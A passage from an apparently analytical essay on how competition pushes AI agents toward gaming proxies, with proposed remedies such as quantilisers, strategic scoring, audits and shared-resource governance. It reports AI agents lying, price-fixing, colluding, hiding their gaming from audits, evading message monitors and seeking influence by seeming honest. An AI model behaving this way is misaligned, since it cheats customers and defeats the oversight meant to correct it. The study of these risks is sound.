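The drift is unavoidable only if nobody can make any of the five premises false, since making one of them false is enough to stop it. On the lake, a pact to run filters can work without every farm joining. Once more than 300 farms run filters, their owners earn more than they would if nobody did, though still $300 less than the owners of farms that stay out. Whether the pact survives depends on how its members respond to earning less than those outside it.

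### Five versions of the argument

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) relies most on the fourth premise, that actors who abstain lose out. When competitors get a chance to sacrifice another value for a better score, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes this passage along with an easily overlooked condition, that competitors cannot avoid the result "given insufficient coordination". Alexander lists four things that have held the process back so far: surplus resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy people such as customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three but thinks it could strengthen coordination.

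In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) puts more weight on the harm that proxies do and the difficulty of correcting them. Trial and error can find a way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning will make tasks with measurable results much easier, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out the others. Police forces, for example, could lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. He expects people to notice such problems and improve the proxies "for a while". Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and they have to correct it by trial and error too, using another measurable proxy.

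Christiano's second danger is that training may produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would score well because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. He says he does not know how often training would produce them. In both cases, Christiano is describing what happens if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants.

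*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another, develop software that also does engineering, and replace their staff. They sell cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Regulators lose track of how the companies work, and production eventually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

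In other versions of the story, engineering is automated first, or the banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Likewise, restraining one company would achieve little, because another would take its place. This argument combines a strong form of the fourth premise with the fifth. However, the versions show only that one writer can imagine different routes to the same end. He uses them to illustrate a mechanism and doesn't measure how strong it is.

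Critch's companies mostly adapt, whereas Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, emphasises replacement. Because AI systems vary and compete, he expects those that act selfishly to spread, even if they have no selfish motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret.

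*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed reason to expect correction to fail. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without people's participation. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. Losses of human influence in one area can cause losses in another, for instance when companies use economic power to influence politics. People could lose influence in this way without any single system seizing control.

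The claim that competition makes drift unavoidable is stronger than the conclusions of its best-known sources. Hendrycks proposes careful design of AI systems' motives, limits on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. Critch considers the problems tractable, and Kulveit and colleagues call for research and new forms of governance.

### When honesty pays

The third premise, that harmful methods are easier ways to gain a little more, is weakest where people deal with each other repeatedly. Nintil argues that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare in social life and that people solve many of them anyway, through friendship, norms and concern for one another. In another of Alexander's examples, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who objects. Nintil answers that somebody would complain over dinner, their relatives would not kill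 them, and the agreement to stop would spread from family to family. The agreement can spread because people can talk privately with others they trust, which the formal dilemma leaves out.

In business, the effect depends on how much a returning customer is worth. Suppose a shop saves $10 by cheating a customer whose future purchases would bring it $50 in profit. Cheating pays only if fewer than one in five cheated customers notice and leave. A restaurant beside a famous monument may never see its customers again, so it can gain even if all of them notice. The same premise is therefore true for the restaurant but false for the shop if enough customers notice and leave. Repeat business protects only the customers, and New York's garages gained it by being lenient.

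Christiano raises a harder problem for reputation. If people give more influence to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. He argues that people can suppress such systems only while they can see something the systems cannot hide. Reputation therefore answers the third premise as long as reviewers can detect deception. To do that with a battery, a reviewer needs to be able to look inside it, not just read its advertisement.

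### How much abstainers lose

An actor can lose something by abstaining and still survive, so the fourth premise holds only if the loss is large enough, and lasts long enough, to drive the actor out or make it give in. Nintil objects that Alexander's account of capitalism assumes perfect competition, which real markets do not have. Firms differ in what they sell and where they sell it, and some workers will accept lower pay for an easier job. This leaves *slack*, which is room to spend money on something other than winning.

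Some of Nintil's other evidence is less helpful. PayPal and its rival X.com merged in 2000 instead of continuing to compete, and makers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to manage the decline of their industry. These cases show that firms can escape a contest, but the European Commission fined the tube makers almost €1.5 billion in 2012 because their cartel had made buyers pay more.

Christiano offered a calculation about slack in a discussion with Critch. Suppose that the average actor saves 99% of its income and another saves only 95%, spending the rest on things it values. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second actor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is smaller still. The second actor's wealth grows by a factor of

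10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

which leaves it with 69% of its original share. At 3% growth a year, that takes about 310 years.

Selection this weak could continue for centuries without eliminating anyone, unlike the 10% advantage per generation in the earlier replicator example. The fourth premise therefore depends on the strength of selection, which could be measured. Christiano's figures also assume that an actor loses only what it spends. That is reasonable for an investor who gives away some income, but not for a drinks seller who would lose every customer to a rival charging a cent less.

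Slack can also shrink. AI Impacts imagines firms using AI to search for pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace. A firm may now be able to absorb the loss from forgoing a slightly more effective pesticide, but it might not be able to if its rivals used AI to find a far more effective one.

### Correction against exploitation

The fifth premise compares how fast gaming grows with how fast the regulator corrects for it. Suppose that gaming grows by 5% a month and that the regulator revises the measure once a year, with each revision removing half of the gaming. Gaming grows by about 80% over the year, and the revision then cuts it to 90% of its starting level. It therefore declines from year to year, even though the competition does not weaken. If gaming grows by 10% a month instead, it more than triples in a year and ends 57% higher even after the revision. The regulator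 could still reduce it by revising the measure every seven months.

In this example, whether the drift continues depends as much on how quickly the regulator acts as on what the rivals do. New entrants can also help, for instance by selling a product that exposes what the old measure missed. But human regulators take months or years to act, while software can change its strategy in minutes. If AI speeds up exploitation but not correction, it becomes more plausible that competition makes the drift unavoidable.

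Critch suggests that regulators might not keep up even if they could, because they may be competing with each other. In one version of his story, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones either follow or lose importance. The proxy they compete over is economic growth. Critch adds that such processes can also be beneficial, citing a proposal by Clark and Hadfield (2019) for a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, and research by Hunt (2020) on industries where competition has raised safety standards.

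Anthropic's change to Claude's business training is a small recent test. Anthropic corrected some of the misconduct in the vending-machine contests between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which entered the Arena only a month apart. Anderson's claim that the misconduct disappeared is too strong, because the price-fixing continued. The lies also returned with Fable 5, so the correction may not have lasted.

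### Would aligned agents help their owners coordinate?

Christiano and others raised an objection to the production web that applies to both the fourth and fifth premises. If each company's AI served its owners, it would presumably notice a disaster coming and help them agree to prevent it. Christiano asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could vanish from a company if every machine in it had that aim. An aligned company could automate, trade and grow as fast as its rivals and then give its shareholders the proceeds. Its automated chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading.

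Critch replied that the board would give up control gradually. At first the automated chief executive consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board orders fewer of them, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

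Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its board content while moving further and further from what the board wants. The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of "alignment". Christiano treats alignment as something a system has or lacks, while Critch treats it as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a very high degree up to perfection. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times does give a number very close to zero, but the calculation applies only if small errors accumulate without being repaired. It therefore assumes the fifth premise and cannot support it.

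A more substantial disagreement is about how much work it takes to stay in control. One participant in the discussion suggested that if a small team could check the system in a couple of days, the system would start out only slightly misaligned, and competition would be the main reason for skipping the checks. If checking took much of the effort that had gone into training the system, the problem would look much more like a failure of alignment. Nobody in 2021 knew which case was closer to the truth for systems that did not yet exist.

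The researcher Carl Shulman argued that a few large states could force a slowdown if trusted AI advisers warned their leaders that they would otherwise die. He noted that states had avoided nuclear war and regulate companies for much less serious reasons. Critch was less confident, and his personal estimate was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. Shulman thought that aligning each AI well with its owner would remove most of the risk, whether the danger came from one system or many.

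Critch also proposed that the parts of each company devoted to production would learn to cooperate with one another against their human owners. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so selection should work against sharing. Christiano had the better argument on this point, because Critch answered that the parts of a company chosen for speed would become good at making deals but gave no example in which such deals favoured production over the owners.

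Christiano's wider objection is less decisive, because an agent can serve its owner faithfully and still make everyone worse off. On the lake, an aligned agent whose owner wanted as much money as possible would switch off the filter. It could also make coordination easier by drafting a pact, checking that the other farms kept to it and warning its owner when it was about to fail, but the owners would have to want a pact. A rival that valued growth for its own sake would have no reason to sign one, and neither would an owner who expected to live on the proceeds and leave before the lake died. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

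Later research strengthens that reservation. Anderson argues that safe agents can form an unsafe group, and he cites two results in support. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond proved that agents which each accept correction may not accept it as a group. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. A developer who has aligned every agent therefore still has to test what the agents do together, although neither result means that a group must behave badly.

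### Could AI make competition less destructive?

AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that these dynamics threaten humanity's survival. The first is that it knows of no case in which destructive competition has had a result that bad. Kulveit and colleagues' account contains a reply, although they did not write it as one. Past competitors needed workers, soldiers and customers, so they could not ruin all of them without harming themselves. If machines fill those roles, history is a weaker guide. The reply depends on how much of people's influence came from being needed. Norway's government receives a lot of oil money and still answers to its voters, though the country was a democracy before it found the oil.

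AI Impacts also suggests that AI could improve matters by giving each side better information about the others' positions. Racing makes most sense when nobody knows who will win, so this information might persuade the laggards to give up. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can skimp on safety to build a powerful AI first, and finds that the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Information can discourage a team that is far behind, but teams that learn they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners. Whether better information reduces the danger probably depends on how close the race is.

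### What would count against each premise

The argument would be worthless if its defenders could explain away every counterexample. For each premise, the table gives an observation that would count against it in a particular market, and a reply that would save the premise only by making it untestable.

| Premise | Observation that would count against it | Reply that would make it true by definition |
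|---|---|---|
| Actors gain resources by scoring on a proxy | High scorers receive no more money, users or compute than low scorers | Whatever brought in the resources was the real proxy |
| Some ways of raising the score harm the goal | An independent check finds that top scorers serve the goal as well as the score suggests, whatever method they used | The goal is whatever the check left out |
| Harmful ways are cheaper at the margin | When the stakes rise, actors improve their work and do not game more | Any cheap method counts as gaming |
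| Abstainers lose out | Honest actors keep their share over many rounds while others game | They will lose eventually |
| Correction is slower than exploitation | The gap between proxy and goal shrinks over several revisions | Any remaining gap proves that correction has failed |

The fourth row matters most for the versions based on natural selection. If selfish traits are those that expand the influence of AIs, it is nearly true by definition that selection favours them, because a trait that spreads through AI systems will usually expand their influence. The substantive part of the claim is that this happens "at the expense of humans". Traits can also spread because they benefit people, as when breeders spread some kinds of dog all over the world by selecting them for being good company. People who choose among AI systems might do the same, or they might choose systems that only appear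 to serve them. Finding out which would require a measure of human benefit that is separate from the systems' popularity.

The word "eventually", which Christiano uses often, causes a similar problem, because no number of successful corrections can disprove a forecast that correction will fail one day. Someone who believes the forecast could make it testable by naming a kind of proxy, such as police complaint figures, and a date by which the gap should have widened despite attempts to close it.

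Existing experiments could not test the fifth premise, that correction would be too slow, because it was built into their design. The vending-machine contests, the simulated audiences and the market for contracts all used a scoring rule that nobody could revise during a run. A better experiment would add a regulator who sees some of the harm and can change the rule, and then vary how often the regulator may act.

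## What weakens the pull of the proxy

If any of the five premises fails, rivals need not drift away from the goal. Designers can try to make a premise fail by limiting how hard an agent optimises, improving the measure, changing what rivals can win, or changing the agents and the rules that bind their owners. Some of these remedies work for a lone agent but not for one whose rivals do not adopt them.

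### Agents that stop short of the highest score

An agent that doesn't insist on the highest possible score is less likely to choose a disastrous strategy. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, an agent that ranks its options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The abstract in MIRI's announcement of her paper gives the example of an AI system that has to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

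Suppose this system can choose among 10,000 trading plans, and the most profitable one would crash the market. A maximiser always picks that plan, whereas a quantiliser that draws at random from the top 1% picks it one time in 100. In general, drawing from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as drawing from the whole list would, so the expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. The designer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful, but most of the list must be safe.

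This caution lowers performance when high scores are mostly deserved. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the highest scorer among 1,000 candidates had an average true value of 2.29, while a random pick from the top 100 would average only about 1.24. An introduction on the forum LessWrong, *explained simply quantilizers*, points out that a designer can vary the percentage to trade performance for safety, and describes quantilisers as "just theoretical right now".

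Karwowski and colleagues limit optimisation by ending training before the true reward can fall. They represent each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each state, which makes it a point inside a shape with flat walls. The proxy and the true reward are directions in this space, and the designer must supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between them. Training moves the agent in the proxy's direction until it meets a wall and has to turn.

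If the new path is at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward, which might then fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°. At that point the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum, so the designer can tell when to stop by watching the proxy alone. Training can continue until the proxy is rising at 17% of its maximum rate if θ is 10°, but it has to stop at 87% if θ is 60°.

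In their simulated worlds, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops whenever any reward within the angle θ might fall. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only 19.3% of experiments, so stopping early makes most sense where a fall would be very harmful. If the real angle is wider than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

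Neither method protects an agent from its rivals. Manheim makes this point about satisficing, or settling for a good enough result. Satisficing can keep an agent from exploiting others or over-optimising by accident, but it does not stop others from exploiting that agent or prevent failures that arise from agents' interactions. Suppose two traders choose from the same 10,000 plans and the more profitable choice wins all the business. A quantiliser that draws at random from the top 1% will tie with a maximiser one time in 100 and otherwise lose. A rival could also plant false evidence that fills the top 1% with bad plans.

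Restraint by every agent may not be enough either. If 100 quantilisers each have a 1% chance of crashing the market, and choose independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Early stopping can also fail among rivals. The angle depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions, so when rivals change their behaviour, a value of θ that was once safe may become too small.

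### Scores that allow for gaming

A designer can also allow for gaming when setting a score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who can then spend money or effort to change what the Jury sees. In one example, a school knows that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

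Suppose pupils from homes with more than 100 books do well, a place at the school is worth 2 to a family, and each book costs 0.04. No family will buy 50 or more books, since 50 books cost as much as the place is worth. If the school requires 150 books, it will therefore admit exactly the families that started with more than 100. Its decisions are perfectly accurate even though any family can buy books to get in. But a family with 120 books has to pay for 30 more that it doesn't want.

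The calculation fails if families face different costs. A family that pays half as much per book can get in with only 51 of its own. The school also has to raise its requirement to 200 if a place becomes worth 4, perhaps because other schools have closed.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for setting near-optimal rules when the cost of a change depends on separate values for the starting point and the end point, as with books. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can come close to the best rule for every kind of cost. On data about review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and with errors in the assumed costs. However, the costs came from a model of spammers, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would adapt.

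Their model treats every change as gaming, which is too pessimistic when people can also improve. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) considers a teacher who sees pupils' test and homework marks but not how they earned them. Suppose an hour of study adds one point to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 1.5 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 1.5 points to the homework mark alone.

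If the grade depends only on the test, cheating is the best use of an hour. If the teacher gives the two marks equal weight, an hour of study adds one point to the grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 0.75. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes study the best choice. But if better methods of cheating add 2.5 points an hour, half an hour of each kind adds 1.25 points to both marks, so no weighting can make study the best choice.

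Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a scoring rule can encourage the effort a designer wants unless agents could do better on the measures by moving that effort into something else. If some rule that rewards higher marks works, a weighted sum of the measures will too. The two rivals in the earlier example had such a strong reason to game because they had only one score, and gaming raised it faster than quality did. A second measure that rose with quality but not with gaming could have made honest work worthwhile.

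Their model has one agent and one evaluator, but the result is also encouraging for contests. If study is the quickest way to a higher grade, pupils who compete for the top grade will study, and fiercer competition will give them more reason to. This breaks down if somebody finds a better way to cheat or to lower other pupils' marks. Pupils must also understand how grading works, because a pupil who wrongly thinks that copying works best may copy. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to agents who don't fully know the rule or how their effort affects what it measures.

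Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable alternative. Hardt et al. and Kleinberg and Raghavan both point out that people can learn about a rule by watching its decisions, and secrecy gives insiders an advantage.

Audits can discourage gaming even when the score stays the same. In the earlier contest between two rivals, full gaming gained an agent an extra 0.1. If an auditor catches a gaming agent one time in ten and takes away its share of the prize, the agent loses at least 0.2 on average, so gaming leaves it worse off. But audits also give agents a reason to hide their gaming. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days on concealment because they expected a check.

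### Must some gaming always remain?

Some qualities will probably go unmeasured no matter how many measures a designer adds. Wang and Huang (2026) therefore argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that gaming by AI systems is "not a correctable bug". In their model, a task has N qualities, the evaluator covers only K of them, and the agent divides limited effort among all N.

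Let β, between 0 and 1, be how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to its principal's real wishes. If quality i is worth w_i to the principal and the evaluator rewards it at a rate r_i, the agent behaves as if its value were

βr_i + (1 − β)w_i, if the evaluator covers it

(1 − β)w_i, if not

The agent therefore undervalues the unmeasured qualities relative to the measured ones and puts too little effort into them. The results below assume that two qualities are equally valuable, that the evaluator rewards one of them at its true value, and that each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

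| β | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value lost, compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

Some distortion remains at every level of β, but at β = 0.1 hardly anyone would notice it. The result therefore shows that the loss is never zero, but not that it is large. Competition could increase the loss, since an agent whose survival depends on its score may have a higher β. Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave settings with several agents to future work.

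Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument fails if the evaluation covers every quality, as mathematical verification sometimes can for software, or if the agent does not respond to evaluation at all. Their proof also assumes that the evaluator reads K qualities separately and ignores the rest, but a single overall score can reflect every quality. If a diner's rating of a meal rises by the right amount whenever any part of the meal improves, a restaurant that maximises the rating will serve the diner perfectly, even though K is 1. A single score does lose information about the separate qualities, as Wang and Huang object, but the restaurant can make the right choices without it. Such a score is hard to get right in practice because the diner may overlook or misjudge something, and adding more scores doesn't necessarily solve that problem.

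The proof also assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve another. Wang and Huang say that a link between qualities would reduce the neglect, but some neglect would remain unless the link was perfect. Yet in the classroom example, the right weights lead pupils to spend all their time studying, even though nobody measures learning directly and pupils can raise their marks without it. An evaluator could also check a few qualities at random each time. If the agent couldn't predict which, all of them would affect its expected score.

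Wang and Huang's warning about agents with many tools is more persuasive. Each tool needs checking, and so may each pair of tools, since one tool's output can be the wrong input for another. If every pair matters, there are 55 things to check with ten tools and 5,050 with 100. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with 100. But this count treats all pairs as equally important, and many may hardly affect the result.

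### Changing what rivals can win

A contest's organiser can also reduce the reward for gaming. In the earlier two-agent contest, the prize was V = 4, a unit of gaming added k = 1.5 points to the score, and each agent valued a unit of quality at λ = 0.3. Moving effort from quality into gaming at first gained an agent 0.5 per unit, more than the 0.3 it lost in quality.

If the organiser now splits 40% of the prize equally, whatever the scores, the agents compete for only 2.4, and the gain from gaming falls to 0.3 per unit. That only matches the cost, and the gain falls further once anyone starts gaming. A test that is harder to manipulate, with k = 1.3, has the same effect. The table shows one agent's payoffs.

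| | Original contest | 40% of the prize split equally | k cut to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent games | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Only this agent games fully | 2.40 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| Only the rival games fully | 1.90 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| Both game fully | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under either change, an agent does better not to game, whatever its rival does. When n agents compete and the organiser splits a fraction f of the prize equally, none has a reason to start gaming if

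(1 − f)V(k − 1)(n − 1)/n² ≤ λ

Both remedies therefore depend on agents caring about quality. If λ is only 0.1, the organiser has to split 80% of the prize equally or cut k to 1.1. If λ is zero, agents gain by gaming as long as k is above 1 and any of the prize depends on scores. The organiser could split the whole prize equally, but then the agents would have no reason to do good work either.

An audit can deter gaming even when λ is zero, meaning the agent doesn't care about quality. In the original contest, such an agent gains 0.4 by gaming fully. If the auditor catches one gaming agent in four and takes away its winnings, the agent loses at least 0.5 on average, which outweighs the gain.

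Selection can also undermine a remedy that depends on λ. Suppose an agent that does not care about quality enters the contest against one that does. When the prize depends entirely on scores, the newcomer wins 2.4 and the other agent wins 1.6. Splitting 40% of the prize equally narrows the gap to 2.24 against 1.76, which would slow the newcomer's growth but not stop it.

The evidence for making scores harder to manipulate is better than the evidence for sharing prizes. Competition made New York's garages more lenient when testing cars, but less so when the test was harder to fake. The calculation for prize sharing assumes a fixed total amount of effort, but real competitors might work less if part of their income were guaranteed. Prize sharing also requires somebody who controls the prize, which few markets have.

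### Governing a shared resource

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how some communities govern shared resources themselves in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite her book for the conclusion that a shared resource can last under conditions such as monitoring, enforceable quotas, and sanctions that become harsher with repeated offences. Manheim takes a more basic condition from the same book, that users must notice or expect a conflict before they can devise a way to manage it.

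On the lake with 1,000 fish farms, an owner who switches off a filter gains $299 a month. If inspectors catch half of these owners each month, the fine has to exceed $598 to make pollution unprofitable. A first fine of $100 would not by itself deter deliberate polluters, but a warning of larger fines could, and the $100 would cost little to an owner whose filter had broken.

AI agents often fail to conserve a resource without such rules. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models shared a simulated fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues argue that owners cannot solve this by restraining their own agents, because unrestrained agents will take more. The shared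 system has to impose limits through prices, quotas or rationing.

They also suggest automatic brakes that slow agents or pause the system when total use gets too high, and advise keeping the trigger secret so agents cannot game it. That advice conflicts with the earlier objection to secrecy. An agent could learn roughly where the trigger was by noticing when the system slowed down. A public price for each request may be more reliable, since it works even if everyone knows it. In the contest over job queues, agents sent millions of requests partly because requests were nearly free.

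### Agents with different owners

Reid and colleagues' report, prepared by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the Australian government, classifies groups of agents by who can govern them, which largely determines the available remedies. A company that runs every agent in a system can change any agent's instructions or permissions. When several companies' agents meet on a marketplace, each company controls only its own, but the marketplace can set rules for all of them. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, so owners have to protect themselves and rely on common standards where they exist.

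Most failures of AI agents harm the companies that run the agents, so those companies have a reason to prevent them. But price-fixing usually benefits the companies and harms their customers, so Reid and colleagues argue that a marketplace should require all sellers to adopt controls against it. These controls include limiting agents' free-form messages, reading their messages and written reasoning, and watching for prices that move together.

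These controls have weaknesses. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to avoid detection by a message monitor could encourage them to find less visible ways of colluding. The monitor's reports would then become another proxy to game. A system that watches prices can mistake honest competition for collusion, because competitors with the same costs may charge identical prices. If it suspended sellers automatically, as Reid and colleagues suggest in one example, it could punish them for competing.

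The threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter an agent as it would a person, because an owner can shut down a program and start an identical copy under another name. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent, and note that reputation systems work only if agents keep the same identity. A fine on the owner can still change behaviour, because the owner chooses which agent to run and what to tell it. But under competition law, authorities have little to punish when pricing agents keep prices high without making an agreement.

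Reward Reports could help authorities find out what owners asked for. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers of AI systems that learn from rewards document what each system optimises, which other metrics they considered and when they will revise the document. Outside auditors could examine these reports, and people could use them to challenge a design in court. A report on the vending-machine contests, for example, would have shown that refunds and lawful pricing did not count towards the score. The proposal predates today's AI agents. Documentation would make a bad proxy easier to spot, but it wouldn't give a company a reason to replace a profitable one.

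Owners can also train their agents to care about more than the score. This in effect raises λ, so it may determine whether sharing a prize can work. Wang and Huang similarly argue that better evaluation and better training each make the other more valuable. But an owner can lose money this way, because an honest agent wins less of the prize than a rival that games the score. Without rules that apply to everyone, the owner may decide it can't afford the more honest agent.

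### Which remedies have been tried on AI agents?

Researchers have tested some remedies on agents built from language models, while others have support only from theory, small simulations or human markets.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilisers | Theory | Limit expected harm if most options are safe |
| Early stopping | Small simulated worlds with one learning agent | No fall in true reward, but 10% to 44% of reward lost on average |
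| Rules that allow for gaming | Real spam data with modelled costs | More accurate than a standard classifier |
| Weighted measures that favour improvement | Theory | Work unless agents can do better on the measures by gaming |
| Sharing part of a prize | The calculation above | Works only if agents care about quality |
| Tests that are harder to manipulate | Vehicle inspections by people | Competition increased leniency less |
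| Enforceable warrants | AI sellers in a simulated shop | Less deception |
| A leader and clear priorities | AI agents sharing a budget | Better group results |
| Instructions to be truthful | AI bidders and AI-written sales pitches | False claims continued |
| Removing harmful business training | Claude Opus 4.8 | Less lying, but price-fixing continued |

The tests on AI agents are more relevant to current systems than the theory is, but they are short and mostly artificial. In a real market, for example, owners could respond to enforceable warrants by retraining their sales agents to make misleading claims that are too vague for a buyer to enforce.
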